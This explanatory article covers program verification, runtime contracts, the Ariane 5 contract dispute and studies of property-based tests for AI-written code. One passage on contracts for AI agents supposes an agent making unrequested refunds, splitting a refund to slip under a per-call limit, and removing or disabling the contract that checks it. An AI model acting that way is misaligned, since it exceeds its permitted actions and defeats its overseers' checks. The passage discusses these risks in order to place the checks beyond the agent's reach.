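Because of these methods, modern tools do not draw their inputs independently, so (1 − p)ⁿ is only a guide. It sometimes overstates the chance of missing a fault. If only one of the integers from 0 to 19 triggers a fault, 20 independent draws would miss it 36% of the time, but Hypothesis normally detects that there are only 20 cases, tries each once and stops. The formula can also understate the chance, since 1,000 slight variations on one input may cover less of the input space than 1,000 independent draws.

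*STADS* (2018) proposes a different estimate for long fuzzing runs, borrowed from ecologists who estimate how many species they have yet to see. It estimates the chance that the next input will show any new behaviour. The chance that the input will expose a new vulnerability is no larger. After 100 hours of one run, the estimated chance of new behaviour was about 2 in 100 million, but the raw estimate was unstable and could change by orders of magnitude within seconds.

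### Checks that work for every input

For some problems, a random check has a small chance of error on every input, even one an adversary chose. The distribution of inputs doesn't matter because the randomness is in the check. The standard example is Freivalds' check of a matrix product.

Suppose a program returns C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. Recomputing the product in the usual way takes about n³ multiplications. Freivalds' check instead draws a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes three matrix-vector products, or about 3n² multiplications. For n = 1,000, that is 3 million multiplications instead of a billion.

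```python
import random

def times(M, v):
    return [sum(a * b for a, b in zip(row, v)) for row in M]

def product_ok(A, B, C, k=20):
    for _ in range(k):
        r = [random.randint(0, 1) for _ in C]
        if times(A, times(B, r)) != times(C, r):
            return False
    return True
```

The function `times` multiplies a matrix by a vector, and `product_ok` repeats the check k times with a new r each time. If C is correct, both sides are always equal, so there are no false alarms on whole numbers. (Rounding errors in floating-point numbers would require a tolerance.)

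If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. The check misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero. Entry i of Dr equals d × rⱼ plus a sum that does not involve rⱼ. Whatever that sum is, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the entry by d, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. Each value has probability 1/2, so one trial misses a wrong C with probability at most 1/2. The trials are independent, so k of them all miss it with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which for k = 20 is less than one in a million.

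Here is a small case in which C has one wrong entry, 51 instead of 50:

> A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]

With r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43), so the check misses the error. With r = (0, 1), the left side is (22, 50) and the right side is (22, 51), so the check catches it. Two of the four possible vectors catch this error, the fewest the proof allows.

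Large AI models spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices, and researchers have applied the check to those products. *Maverick* (2026) uses it in a scheme for outsourcing a language model's calculations to an untrusted computer. That version does arithmetic in a finite number system and draws the entries of r from the whole system instead of only 0 and 1, so a single trial misses an error with probability at most one divided by the number of elements in the system. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured the check on three kinds of chip and found that its overhead relative to the multiplication falls in proportion to 1/n as the matrices grow.

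### Programs that test and correct themselves

Freivalds' check accepts or rejects one answer at a time. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed a way to test a whole program without knowing any correct answers, and then to get correct answers from a program that is sometimes wrong. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains the method with a program P that should return the remainder when x is divided by some number, here 7.

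The remainder of x + y can be found by adding the remainders of x and y and taking the remainder of the result. For example, when divided by 7, 38 and 62 leave remainders of 3 and 6, which sum to 9, and 9 leaves 2. Their sum, 100, also leaves 2. The self-test draws random pairs x and y and checks that P(x), P(y) and P(x + y) satisfy this rule. A program that always returns 0 would pass, much as a program for 2ˣ passes the earlier test for eˣ. A second check therefore draws a random z and requires P(z + 1) to be one more than P(z), or 0 if P(z) is 6. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved that a program that nearly always passes both checks gives the right answer on most inputs, but most metamorphic properties have no such theorem.

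Being right on most inputs is enough for the second step. To find the remainder of 100, the self-corrector splits 100 into two random parts, such as 38 and 62, runs P on each and adds the results. (If the second part would be negative, it adds a large multiple of 7.) Suppose P is wrong on at most one input in five. Each part on its own is a uniformly random number, so the chance that P is wrong on either part is at most 2/5, and the sum is right at least 3/5 of the time. Repeating this with new splits and taking the most common result gives the right answer with a probability as close to 1 as the user likes. This works even if P is always wrong on 100.

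For multiplication followed by taking a remainder, the self-test with Warmbrand's constants needs about 5,000 rounds of its first check to show with 95% confidence that the program is wrong on less than 1/16 of inputs. A tester who could look up the right answers would need 48 passing tests to reach the same bound. The self-test also depends on an equation that links the answer for any input to the answers for random inputs. Multiplication of whole numbers, matrices and polynomials has such equations, but a booking system doesn't.

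### Extremely low failure rates

Most software has no such structure, so it can only be tested in the ordinary way, under realistic conditions. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that such testing cannot establish failure rates as low as aircraft and nuclear plants require. A typical requirement is a probability of failure of at most one in a billion during a 10-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once every 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

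Butler and Finelli also reject two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the bugs already fixed. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six stages of repair. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two of the three will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would also take far too much testing.

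The argument assumes that tests run at about the speed of real use. Butler and Finelli accept that a system with one input a day could be tested in about 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Computers have become much faster since, so this exception now covers more systems. A flight controller with 10 inputs per second must fail on no more than about 3 inputs in a million billion, so the 3/n rule requires about a million billion passes. For a small function that keeps no data between calls, a large cluster running a billion tests per second could run that many in under two weeks.

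A real controller keeps data between calls, so its tests have to replay long flights and check every response. Running tests faster also doesn't improve the choice of inputs. If a dangerous combination of events occurs once in 100 million flights and the input generator never draws it, the software can pass every test and still fail ten times as often as its target allows. A proof that covers most inputs reduces the number of tests needed. Ray and Thakkar calculate that if a proof covers all but one in a thousand of the inputs that occur in use, bounding the failure rate at one in a billion takes 3 million passes on the remaining inputs instead of 3 billion.

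## What do assertions and contracts catch while a program is in use?

An assertion or contract that stays on after release checks the inputs that actually occur, so nobody has to guess their distribution. It also checks far more inputs than most tests do. A test with 100 inputs will usually miss a fault that affects one call in 10,000, but a service that handles a million calls a day would encounter it after about 14 minutes on average.

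A runtime check reports a fault only when it happens. By then a real user's call has gone wrong, and the program can only limit the damage. This is a serious weakness for software such as a rocket's guidance system, where the first failure can destroy the rocket.

### A checked call, step by step

The function below records a refund on a customer's order.

```python
def refund(order, amount):
    assert 0 < amount <= order.paid - order.refunded  # precondition
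    before = order.refunded
    order.refunded += amount
    assert order.refunded == before + amount          # postcondition
```

Suppose a customer has paid €100 and the shop's program calls `refund(order, 30)`.

1. The precondition requires a positive amount that is no larger than what is left to refund. That is €100, so 30 passes.
2. The function saves the old total, 0, because the postcondition will need it.
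3. It adds 30 to the total.
4. The postcondition compares the new total with 0 + 30. They match, and the call returns.

If the program then tries to refund €80, the precondition fails because only €70 remains. The function has not changed anything yet. The mistake is in the calling code, which Python's error message identifies.

Suppose the third step wrongly reads `order.refunded = amount`, which replaces the old total instead of adding to it. The first refund of €30 still passes every check. On a second refund of €20, the total becomes 20 instead of 50, and the postcondition fails. The caller met the precondition, so the fault is in `refund`. Without the postcondition, the order would show only €20 refunded, and the program could refund another €80, bringing the customer's refunds to €130 on a €100 order.

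This way of assigning blame assumes that the contract is right. If the shop sometimes adds compensation to a refund, the €80 may be legitimate and the precondition too strict. The caller may also have received the wrong amount from another function, so the programmer may have to trace it further back.

Assertions shorten the search for a fault. *Assert Use in GitHub Projects*, by Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues, describes an experiment in which researchers planted faults in a program and counted the functions between the faulty line and the place where the program detected an error. Adding assertions made the faults significantly easier to locate. In a second experiment, adding assertions also helped, but only up to a point, after which their quality mattered more than their number.

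Assertions are meant for bugs, but some failures have other causes. The computer scientist John Regehr gives the example of a program that asserts that it has opened a file. Even a correct program can fail to open a file because of the state of the disk. Ordinary code should handle such failures, because it still runs when someone switches the assertions off.

### What should happen when a check fails?

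C++26, the 2026 version of the programming language C++, offers four answers. According to wrocpp (2026), a community site about C++, the standards committee voted contracts into the language in March 2026. The compiler GCC has supported them since version 16.1, released on April 30. In C++26, a similar function could look like this:

```cpp
int new_total(const int paid, const int refunded, const int amount)
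    pre (0 < amount && amount <= paid - refunded)
    post (total: total == refunded + amount)
{
    return refunded + amount;
}
```

The keyword `pre` introduces a precondition, and `post` introduces a postcondition. In the postcondition, `total` stands for the result. `contract_assert` introduces an assertion inside the function. Preconditions and postconditions are part of the function's declaration, so they are visible to callers and analysis tools (InfoQ, 2026).

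The table shows what each mode does when a condition is false, using the €80 request as an example. The "handler" is a function that the user can replace, for instance with one that writes to a log.

| Mode | What the program does | The €80 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Skips the check and continues | Goes through unnoticed |
| Observe | Calls the handler and continues | Goes through, but the handler can log it |
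| Enforce | Calls the handler, then stops | Does not go through, and the handler can log it |
| Quick-enforce | Stops immediately | Does not go through, and the handler leaves no log |

Stopping the program prevents further damage, but if one bad refund stops a shop's whole website, every customer is affected. Anyone who finds an input that breaks a contract can then take the site down repeatedly. In enforce mode, the handler can avoid this by throwing an exception, which abandons the current call and lets other code take over. The shop's program could then refuse the refund and refer it to an employee. It may also have to undo changes, because the order already contains the wrong total when the postcondition of the faulty `refund` fails.

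Observe mode is useful for contracts that nobody fully trusts yet. wrocpp describes a gradual approach in which developers only log violations in a staging system (a copy of the live system used for final checks) and enforce the contracts in the live system. The same approach would suit AI-written contracts, since some may be too strict and would stop correct code.

The working draft of the C++ standard lets the implementation choose the mode of a C++26 contract, and even allows different modes for different evaluations of the same condition. In GCC, the person who compiles the program, who may not have written the contract, sets the mode with an option. The default is enforce, according to wrocpp. A reader therefore can't tell from the source code whether the program will check a condition.

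This was controversial. *Make Contracts Reliably Non-Ignorable* (2025) proposed additional kinds of contract that would always stop the program when violated. Another committee paper, *Are C++ Contracts Ready to Ship in C++26?*, raised the possibility of delaying contracts and noted that the committee had removed a major feature from C++11 and added a refined version in C++20. The committee kept contracts in C++26. A May 2026 guide from wrocpp lists only the three ordinary keywords, and a compiler option can switch off all three.

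Escher Technologies (2025), which promotes its own contract-checking tool, notes that a C++26 postcondition can't refer to the value a variable had at the start of the call. The Python function needs such a value and saves it as `before`. The C++ function avoids the problem by returning a new total and leaving its inputs unchanged.

### Which checks can stay on?

The time a check takes matters mainly in relation to the work it checks. Binary search repeatedly halves the part of a sorted list it has to look at, so it needs only about 20 comparisons to find a value among a million elements. Checking its precondition, that the list is sorted, takes 999,999 comparisons, so leaving the check on would make the search about 50,000 times slower. Checking that a sorting function's output is in order takes the same number of comparisons, but sorting a million elements takes roughly 20 million, so that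 check adds only about 5%.

When a check is too slow, a faster one can sometimes replace part of it. For example, one comparison can confirm that a binary search found the right element, but it can't confirm that an element the search failed to find is really missing. The slow check can also run on a random sample of calls. In the service with a million calls a day, a fault that affects one call in 10,000 occurs about 100 times a day, so checking 1% of calls would catch it about once a day.

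Checks must not change the program's data, because the program would then behave differently with the checks off. Suppose a shop's program contains this line:

```python
assert queue.pop(0) == order_id
```

An assertion that calls `pop(0)` to check the next order in a queue also removes that order. Python's `-O` option skips assertions, so the order stays in the queue and the shop may ship it twice. Tests run with assertions on would not reveal this. Removing the order on one line and checking it in an assertion on the next avoids the problem. C++26 treats variables inside a contract's condition as constants, which prevents the simplest mistakes of this kind, but a function that the condition calls can still change data.

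When checks are turned off, readers can still see from the conditions what the programmer expected, but the program keeps running when a condition is false. The think-cell *Trip Report* on a C++ committee meeting lists the ability to turn contracts off as a pitfall, and says that the quick-enforce mode has very little overhead by design.

### The Ariane 5 dispute

The best-known argument about contracts concerns the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on June 4, 1996. The rocket veered off course after about 40 seconds, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that the project had reused from Ariane 4:

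1. Two identical units measured the rocket's orientation and movement, one active and one as a backup. Part of their software aligned them before launch, and it kept running after lift-off although Ariane 5 no longer needed it.
2. This part calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4.
3. The software tried to convert the value to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The value was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
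4. The specification required a unit to shut down after any error. Both units ran the same software, so both shut down, and the rocket lost its guidance.

The developers had known that conversions could fail for seven variables, but they protected only four because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three, including the horizontal bias, could not get too large, which was true for Ariane 4.

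Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argue that the real error behind the Ariane 5 crash was reusing the software without a precise specification, and that a contract would "probably" have prevented the crash. They propose the precondition `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`. They write that this check could have failed during testing or during the flight, although limited computing power would probably have forced the developers to switch it off before the flight. They put most weight on a third possibility, that reviewers would have compared every call with the precondition and noticed the conflict with Ariane 5.

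Garlington (1997), a developer of flight-control software, disputes all of this in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*. Garlington first points out that the proposed precondition is wrong. It checks a value that is already an integer, but the error occurred earlier, when the software converted a floating-point number to an integer. The precondition also has no lower limit, so it would accept a negative number too large to convert. Two experts on contracts wrote it after the accident, when the cause was already known.

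Even with a correct precondition, reviewers would have had to work out how large the value could get on Ariane 5. That depended on the rocket's trajectory, which the project's partners had agreed to leave out of the specification for the units. Tests would also have needed Ariane 5's trajectory, because the precondition holds on Ariane 4's.

A contract would have added little during the flight, because the computer did detect the error. The inquiry board concluded that the decision to shut down the processor "finally proved fatal", and a contract that stopped the program would have had the same effect. The board recommended that such units always keep sending the best data they have. In an earlier draft, Garlington replies that this could hide the hardware failures the shutdown was meant to handle, and that choosing the right response is very hard when the system can neither stop nor ask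 a person.

The draft also objects to testing with checks on and then switching them off. Removing the checks changes the program's timing, so the tests can miss faults that depend on timing. Garlington had also documented compilers that produced wrong code only when the checks were off. A team could test the program in full both with and without the checks, but that takes time away from other tests.

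Garlington has the stronger argument about running the checks. On documentation, the inquiry board's findings partly support Jézéquel and Meyer. The board found that the specification didn't state the software's limits, and that stating them would have helped reveal the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. A precondition can state such a limit, but someone still has to compare it with the new use. The board also found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the failure, with or without a contract. Jézéquel later replied that the original paper had been "much less ambitious" than Garlington assumed.

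### Do programs with more assertions have fewer bugs?

Researchers have also looked for an effect across many programs, with weak results. *Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball, 2006) studied two commercial components at Microsoft whose developers used assertions systematically. Files with a higher density of assertions had a significantly lower density of faults, and assertions had found a large percentage of the faults in the bug database. Casalnuovo and colleagues describe the correlation as small.

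Casalnuovo and colleagues examined 69 popular C and C++ projects with 35 million lines of code. They identified bug fixes by searching developers' descriptions of their changes for words such as "bug" and "fix". After allowing for the lines of code added and the number of developers, they found that functions with more assertions had slightly fewer bug fixes. Their figures imply that assertions explained less than 0.1% of the variation between functions, compared with almost 9% for the number of developers.

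Even this small effect disappeared when the same researchers repeated the study. *Replication of Assert Use in GitHub Projects* reports that their software had often assigned changes to the wrong function. For example, when a developer added a new function, the software could attribute the change to the function above it. After they corrected this, assertions were associated with slightly more bug fixes, and the researchers found no evidence of an effect on defects in general.

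Kochhar and Lo (2017), in *Revisiting assert use in GitHub projects*, applied the original study's method to 185 Java projects. They report that the first assertion in a function is associated with 3.2% fewer bugs, and each additional one with 1.3% fewer. But they extracted the changes with the same command as the original study, so their data may contain the same mistake.

There are other reasons to doubt that such correlations measure the value of runtime checks. Developers often add assertions because they have just found a bug. Casalnuovo and colleagues read 96 bug fixes that included new assertions, and in 48 of them the assertion supported the fix. Functions like these have both more bugs and more assertions, even if each assertion prevents the next bug. An assertion that exposes a bug also leads to a bug fix, which makes the function look more buggy. Many of the assertions in these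 projects checked something simple, such as whether a variable had a value, and full postconditions might do better.

Experiments with planted faults avoid some of these problems. In one that Casalnuovo and colleagues describe, Java's built-in checks detected 11% of the faults and assertions detected another 53%. At least a third of the faults went undetected.

### Contracts on the actions of AI agents

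These studies are only indirect evidence about AI-written code, since they measured code written by people, and they did not test contracts on the actions of AI agents. Contracts can easily check those actions, though, because an agent acts by calling functions, such as one that sends an email or refunds a customer. If an agent handling a shop's complaints requests an €80 refund that violates the precondition of `refund`, the check can reject the request before any money moves. Because the agent called the function, the violation points to a mistake by the agent, and the program can return the error message so that the agent can correct the amount or ask a person.

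Such a contract checks each call separately, so it can miss harm caused by a series of valid calls. An agent could fully refund 500 orders that no customer had complained about, and each refund would satisfy the precondition. To prevent this, the contract needs access to more information, such as the day's total refunds or a record of complaints. Limits on single calls are also easy to get around. If the contract allows at most €50 per refund, an agent trying to refund €80 can make two refunds of €40, perhaps simply because it received an error message saying that €80 was too much.

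An agent that can edit the program can also remove the contract or compile the program in ignore mode. The check should therefore run where the agent can't change it, for example on the payment server instead of in the agent's own code.

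## How many more faults do property tests find than example tests?

Researchers have mostly measured the number of faults found, and their results range from no difference to 50 times as many. Much of this range comes from whether they compared single tests, whole sets of tests, or strong properties with weak ones. A better way to check AI-written code would find more faults, but it would also raise few false alarms and take less human time for each accepted change. These goals can conflict, since a check that rejected every change would catch every fault but leave someone to read all the code.

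### Human-written code

How many faults a property finds depends heavily on how strong it is. Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues (2012), in *What Good Are Strong Specifications?*, measured this on 21 classes from EiffelBase, the standard library of data structures for Meyer's language Eiffel. Programmers had used the library for more than 20 years, and it already had ordinary contracts. The researchers, who included Meyer, left the code unchanged and wrote a second set of contracts that describe almost everything each operation does. A tool then ran the operations on random inputs with each set of contracts and recorded the violations, trying nearly 87 million test cases over 1,680 hours.

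One operation inserts a second list into a list, just after the current position. The ordinary postcondition requires the new length to be the sum of the two old lengths and the position to stay the same. The strong postcondition requires the new list to be exactly the elements up to the position, then the inserted list, then the rest. If the position is before the first element, inserting u-n into f-o-l-d should give u-n-f-o-l-d, but the code produced f-u-n-o-l-d. The ordinary postcondition accepted this because the length was right.

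| | Ordinary contracts | Strong contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Faults traced directly to the code | 48 | 103 |
| Failures caused by an earlier fault that no contract had caught | 12 | 1 |
| False alarms from wrong contracts | 15 | 0 |
| Size of the contracts relative to the code | 0.20 | 0.46 |

Of the 110 directly traced faults, 41 appeared with both sets of contracts, 62 only with the strong contracts and 7 only with the ordinary ones. Four of those seven were missed with the strong contracts because the researchers had tightened some preconditions, which ruled out the inputs that triggered them. Eiffel's developers confirmed 107 of the 110 as real bugs.

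The strong contracts raised no false alarms partly because the researchers had spent about a week testing and correcting them. Writing them had taken about a month. Polikarpova and colleagues calculated that the contracts found roughly four faults per day of work, but that includes faults the ordinary contracts also caught. Counting only the 62 faults that the ordinary contracts missed, the rate is about two and a half per day. In a smaller trial, a bachelor's student spent about 50 hours writing strong contracts for nine C# classes. The contracts exposed nine faults, though the library's developers did not confirm them.

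Data structures suit this method well, and the researchers warn that other software may be harder to specify. The study compares contracts only with other contracts, so it doesn't show whether property tests find more faults than example tests.

Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, made that comparison. They studied 426 Python programs that use Hypothesis, and planted mutants in 40 of the projects to see which tests would notice. The average property-based test caught about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test. (A unit test checks one small piece of code, usually on chosen examples.)

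This ratio compares single tests, and projects can have many more unit tests than property-based tests. At a ratio of 50, 10 property-based tests and 500 unit tests would catch the same total number of mutants, counting a mutant once for each test that catches it. A property-based test also runs many inputs and usually takes longer to write, and developers may choose to write one for code that is especially easy to test. The ratio is good evidence that one property can replace many examples, but it doesn't mean that adding properties to a project will reveal 50 times as many faults.

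The mutants were also fairly easy to trigger. Ravi and Coblenz found that 76% of the mutants the tests caught were caught within the first 20 random inputs. A fault that affects 1 input in 1,000 would appear that early only about 2% of the time. Tests that checked for exceptions, for the type of a value, or for whether a collection contained an item were over 19 times as effective as other kinds of property-based test, even though such properties are often weak. This is probably because many mutants make a program crash or return the wrong kind of value. Faults in AI-written code that has already passed some tests are probably less obvious.

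### AI-written code that has passed its tests

In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues ran AI-written property-based tests on programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. The programs had already passed the unit tests for HumanEval and MBPP+, two collections of short programming tasks. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of them failed the property-based tests. On MBPP+, between 3.6% and 7.4% of the programs that had also passed a larger, hidden set of tests still failed the property-based ones.

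An AI model might write properties that its own programs satisfy, for instance because it misread the task the same way both times. To check for this bias, Holloway and colleagues compared properties written by different models, and they concluded that it does not explain the failure rates.

Of the failures examined by hand, 26% exposed errors in the benchmarks' own reference solutions. If a benchmark takes its expected outputs from a faulty reference solution, a program with the same fault will pass every example test, however many there are. A property written from the task description doesn't depend on the reference solution, which is an advantage over example tests whose expected outputs come from existing code.

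A correct program can fail a property that is too strong, so the failure rates are not the same as the share of programs with faults. The rates also don't show that properties are better than examples in general, because all the programs had already passed example tests. The faults that examples catch easily were therefore gone, and a second set of example tests might have found some of the remaining faults.

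Property tests find more faults in code from weaker models. *From Prompts to Properties* (2025) applied property-based tests to programs by StarCoder and CodeLlama, two older models. Between 18% and 23% of the programs failed outright, and another 30–32% only partly satisfied the properties. The properties omitted 9–13% of the tasks' constraints.

### The same model writing both kinds of test

A fairer comparison has one model write both kinds of test for the same code. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) did this with Claude Sonnet 4. Both kinds of test targeted 16 of HumanEval's own solutions that had failed an extended version of the benchmark with about 80 times as many tests. The study is therefore better evidence about AI-written tests than about AI-written code.

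The two styles did equally well. Each caught 11 of the 16 faults. They caught 9 in common, so together they caught 13. The four faults that only one style caught show how much depends on the inputs:

- **Fibonacci numbers:** The solution is too slow for large inputs. The example tests went up to 35, while the property-based tests went up to 100 and hit the time limit. The property itself only required the result not to be negative.
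- **Dictionary keys:** The function should check whether all keys are in the same case, but it stops checking after the second key. Random dictionaries exposed this, and the hand-picked ones did not.
- **Spaces in text:** The function should turn two trailing spaces into two underscores, but it returns only one. An example test tried exactly this input, and the random strings never contained it.
- **Prime numbers:** The function gives the wrong result for zero and negative numbers. The example tests included both, but the property-based tests drew only numbers from 1 upwards.

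The study had so few tasks that it could have missed a sizeable difference. Even if one style caught every fault the other did, it would have had to catch at least six more to be significantly better at the usual 5% level.

The two kinds of test differed more in their false alarms. Before counting faults, the researchers removed wrong tests, such as those with an incorrect expected output. They removed 48 of the 468 example tests (about 10%) and 7 of the 146 property-based tests (about 5%). Twelve of the 16 tasks had at least one wrong example test, and five had at least one wrong property-based test.

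If an AI system submitted 1,000 functions, 50 of them faulty, and the same rates applied, either kind of test would catch about 34 of the faulty functions. Of the 950 correct ones, about 710 would fail because of a wrong example test and about 300 because of a wrong property. Someone would have to deal with about 21 false alarms for every fault that example tests caught, and about 9 for every fault that property-based tests caught. Even with property-based tests, the false alarms would take up a lot of a supervisor's time if nobody filtered the tests first. The rates may be lower for simpler tasks, since Tanaka and colleagues chose theirs for their tricky inputs.

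### PBT-Bench

The largest direct comparison is PBT-Bench. Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and divided them into 100 problems. An AI model proposed the bugs, and the researchers reviewed each one. Every bug breaks a rule in the library's documentation but leaves the existing tests passing. Each is at least two calls below the functions that users call directly, which makes it hard to find by reading the code. For each bug, the researchers had a property-based test that could find it within 200 random inputs.

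An AI agent receives the faulty library and its documentation and writes a file of tests. A bug counts as found if at least one test fails on the faulty library and passes once the researchers repair that bug alone. The main score is recall, the share of a problem's bugs that the agent finds, averaged over all problems. Tests that fail on correct code do not affect the score, so recall does not measure false alarms.

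Each model worked under two sets of instructions. Under the open-ended set, it had to understand the library, look for behaviour the existing tests did not cover, and write a failing test. These instructions did not mention properties. Hypothesis was not installed and no agent installed it, so all the tests were example tests. The other set required Hypothesis and explained three kinds of property: round trips, comparisons with a reference model, and invariants. The agent had to write at least five tests, each covering one documented rule, and was not to hunt for a particular bug first.

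The researchers ran eight models three times on each problem under each set of instructions, for a total of 4,800 runs. They later added a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, with two full rounds of example tests and four of property-based tests.

| Model | Recall with example tests | Recall with property-based tests | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% | +6.7 |
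| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% | +41.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% | +24.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% | +5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 62.8% | +6.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | −3.2 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 58.1% | +20.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 54.3% | +22.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% | −8.0 |

Average recall across the nine models rose by about a quarter, from 53% to 66%. The changes for GLM, Gemini and DeepSeek were small enough to be due to chance, but Grok did significantly worse with property-based tests. The best result was Sonnet's 83.4%. Opus 4.8 came close, both with the same agent software and in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where it reached 78.6%.

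### Properties or thoroughness?

Opus 4.8's gain, the largest, probably has little to do with properties. The open-ended instructions asked for a failing test, and Opus usually stopped once it had one. It found at least one bug in 97% of problems but every bug in only 12%. Problems contain 3.65 bugs on average, so stopping after one keeps recall low. Under the same instructions, Sonnet wrote a median of eight test functions per problem, compared with two for Opus. Sonnet's example tests found 76.7% of the bugs, and switching to properties added only 6.7 percentage points.

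Jing and colleagues tested this with a third set of instructions. These still required Hypothesis and told the agent to cover the whole specification instead of hunting for one bug, but left out the explanation of the three kinds of property, the target of five tests and the template. Opus reached 80.8%, almost the same as with the full instructions, so it evidently knew how to write properties without being taught.

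The researchers think the instruction to cover everything probably produced most of Opus's gain, but their experiment can't separate its effect from that of the switch to Hypothesis. That would take another set of runs in which the agent writes example tests with the same instruction. Without those runs, the 42-point gain is an upper estimate of what properties contributed for this model. Anyone using an AI agent can still benefit from asking it to test every documented rule, whichever kind of test it writes.

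Other models did benefit from the explanation. Qwen 3.6 Plus's recall rose from 53.5% to 71.3% with the shorter instructions and to 78.0% with the full ones. DeepSeek's recall fell from 64% to 50% with the shorter instructions and was 61% with the full ones, but it produced no test file in 22% of the runs with the shorter instructions. On problems where every run produced a file, its recall rose at each step, from 59% to 62% to 71%. The researchers treat the results for models other than Opus as indicative, because they ran the shorter instructions months later and on different machines.

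The choice of bugs also favours properties. Jing and colleagues excluded bugs that depend on files, clocks or other outside effects, and kept only those that a property-based test could find. They also dropped problems that both Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1 had solved completely in a trial run. PBT-Bench therefore measures how well agents use properties on bugs that property tests can find. It doesn't measure what share of all bugs those are. AI-written property tests do find bugs in real software, though. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the 180 reports that Naziri and colleagues filed.

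### How the two kinds of test fail

Example tests and property-based tests missed bugs for different reasons. The researchers read 20 failures for each model and set of instructions. Among the example tests, 59% of the failures came from a wrong assertion, usually because the agent had worked out the wrong expected value. Another 32% came from trying only a few hand-picked inputs, none of which triggered the bug.

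With property-based tests, the trouble was mostly in the inputs. In 31% of the failures, the agent had misused a Hypothesis function called `assume`, which discards any input that doesn't meet a condition. Someone testing the faulty quicksort might write:

```python
assume(len(set(xs)) == len(xs))
```

This discards every list with a repeated element. The permutation property below it would be correct, but the test would pass on any number of inputs, because only repeated elements trigger the fault. In another 31% of failures, the input generator covered the wrong range. A test of the password-hashing library would miss the bug in this way if it only drew hash lengths up to 512, since the bug starts at 513. Tanaka and colleagues' prime-number tests started at 1 and had the same problem.

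An example test with a wrong expected value will usually fail on correct code, so someone has to investigate and can discover the mistake. A property-based test that discards the important inputs passes, so nobody has a reason to check it. Property-based tests can therefore save supervisors time on false alarms but give them more false reassurance. Checking the input generators by hand would reduce that risk but use up some of the time saved.

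Of the 365 bugs, there were two that no model reliably detected. One affects almost any input, but only when the program updates one two-way dictionary from another, which agents rarely tested. The other affects only configuration files that split one table into three or more parts and mix those parts with others. Even if an agent wrote a suitable property, the test would have little chance of generating such a file.

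The two kinds of test fail in different ways, so using both finds more bugs. Sonnet's property-based tests found 317 of the 365 bugs in at least two of three runs. Adding its own example tests raised this to 347, or 95%. Adding another model's example tests or properties instead found fewer new bugs. The combination doubles the number of test runs, so part of the improvement may come from trying more tests. Still, the result agrees with the smaller study, in which the combination caught 13 faults and each style alone caught 11.

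### Does feedback from properties improve the code?

Finding a fault is only useful if someone fixes it, and an AI system can often do that itself. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PGS*, built a system called the Property-Generated Solver around this idea. It works in five steps:

1. One model writes a program from a description of the task.
2. A second model writes five candidate properties. The system discards any that contradict the example tests supplied with the task.
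3. The second model also produces 64 inputs. The system inserts the properties into the program as assertions and runs it on these inputs.
4. If any inputs violate a property, the system picks the shortest one. It reports that input to the first model, together with the program's output and the property it broke.
5. The first model revises the program, and the process repeats up to five times.

Suppose a program should list the prime factors of a number, and for 4 it returns only [2]. An ordinary test report would give the expected output, [2, 2], while the property-based report shows that the factors multiply to 2 instead of 4. The property-based report shows the model which rule the program broke, and the system can produce it without having the right answer.

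A task counted as solved if the final program passed all hidden tests. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, the model DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 64.4% of tasks without revision and 76.5% with the full system. That 12.1-point gain mostly reflects feedback and extra attempts. Self-Edit, a method that lets a model revise its code after seeing test results, reached 73.6%, also with five attempts. The new system solved 2.9 points more than Self-Edit.

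The other models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 63.1% of problems without revision, 72.8% with the best competing method in the main comparison and 75.5% with properties. Across six models, the advantage of properties over the best competitor was 1.5 to 3.6 points on LiveCodeBench and 3.9 to 6.0 points on the harder CodeContests. On SWE-bench, where models fix real bugs in existing software, the advantage was 2.1 to 4.7 points, but the only competitor was a single coding agent.

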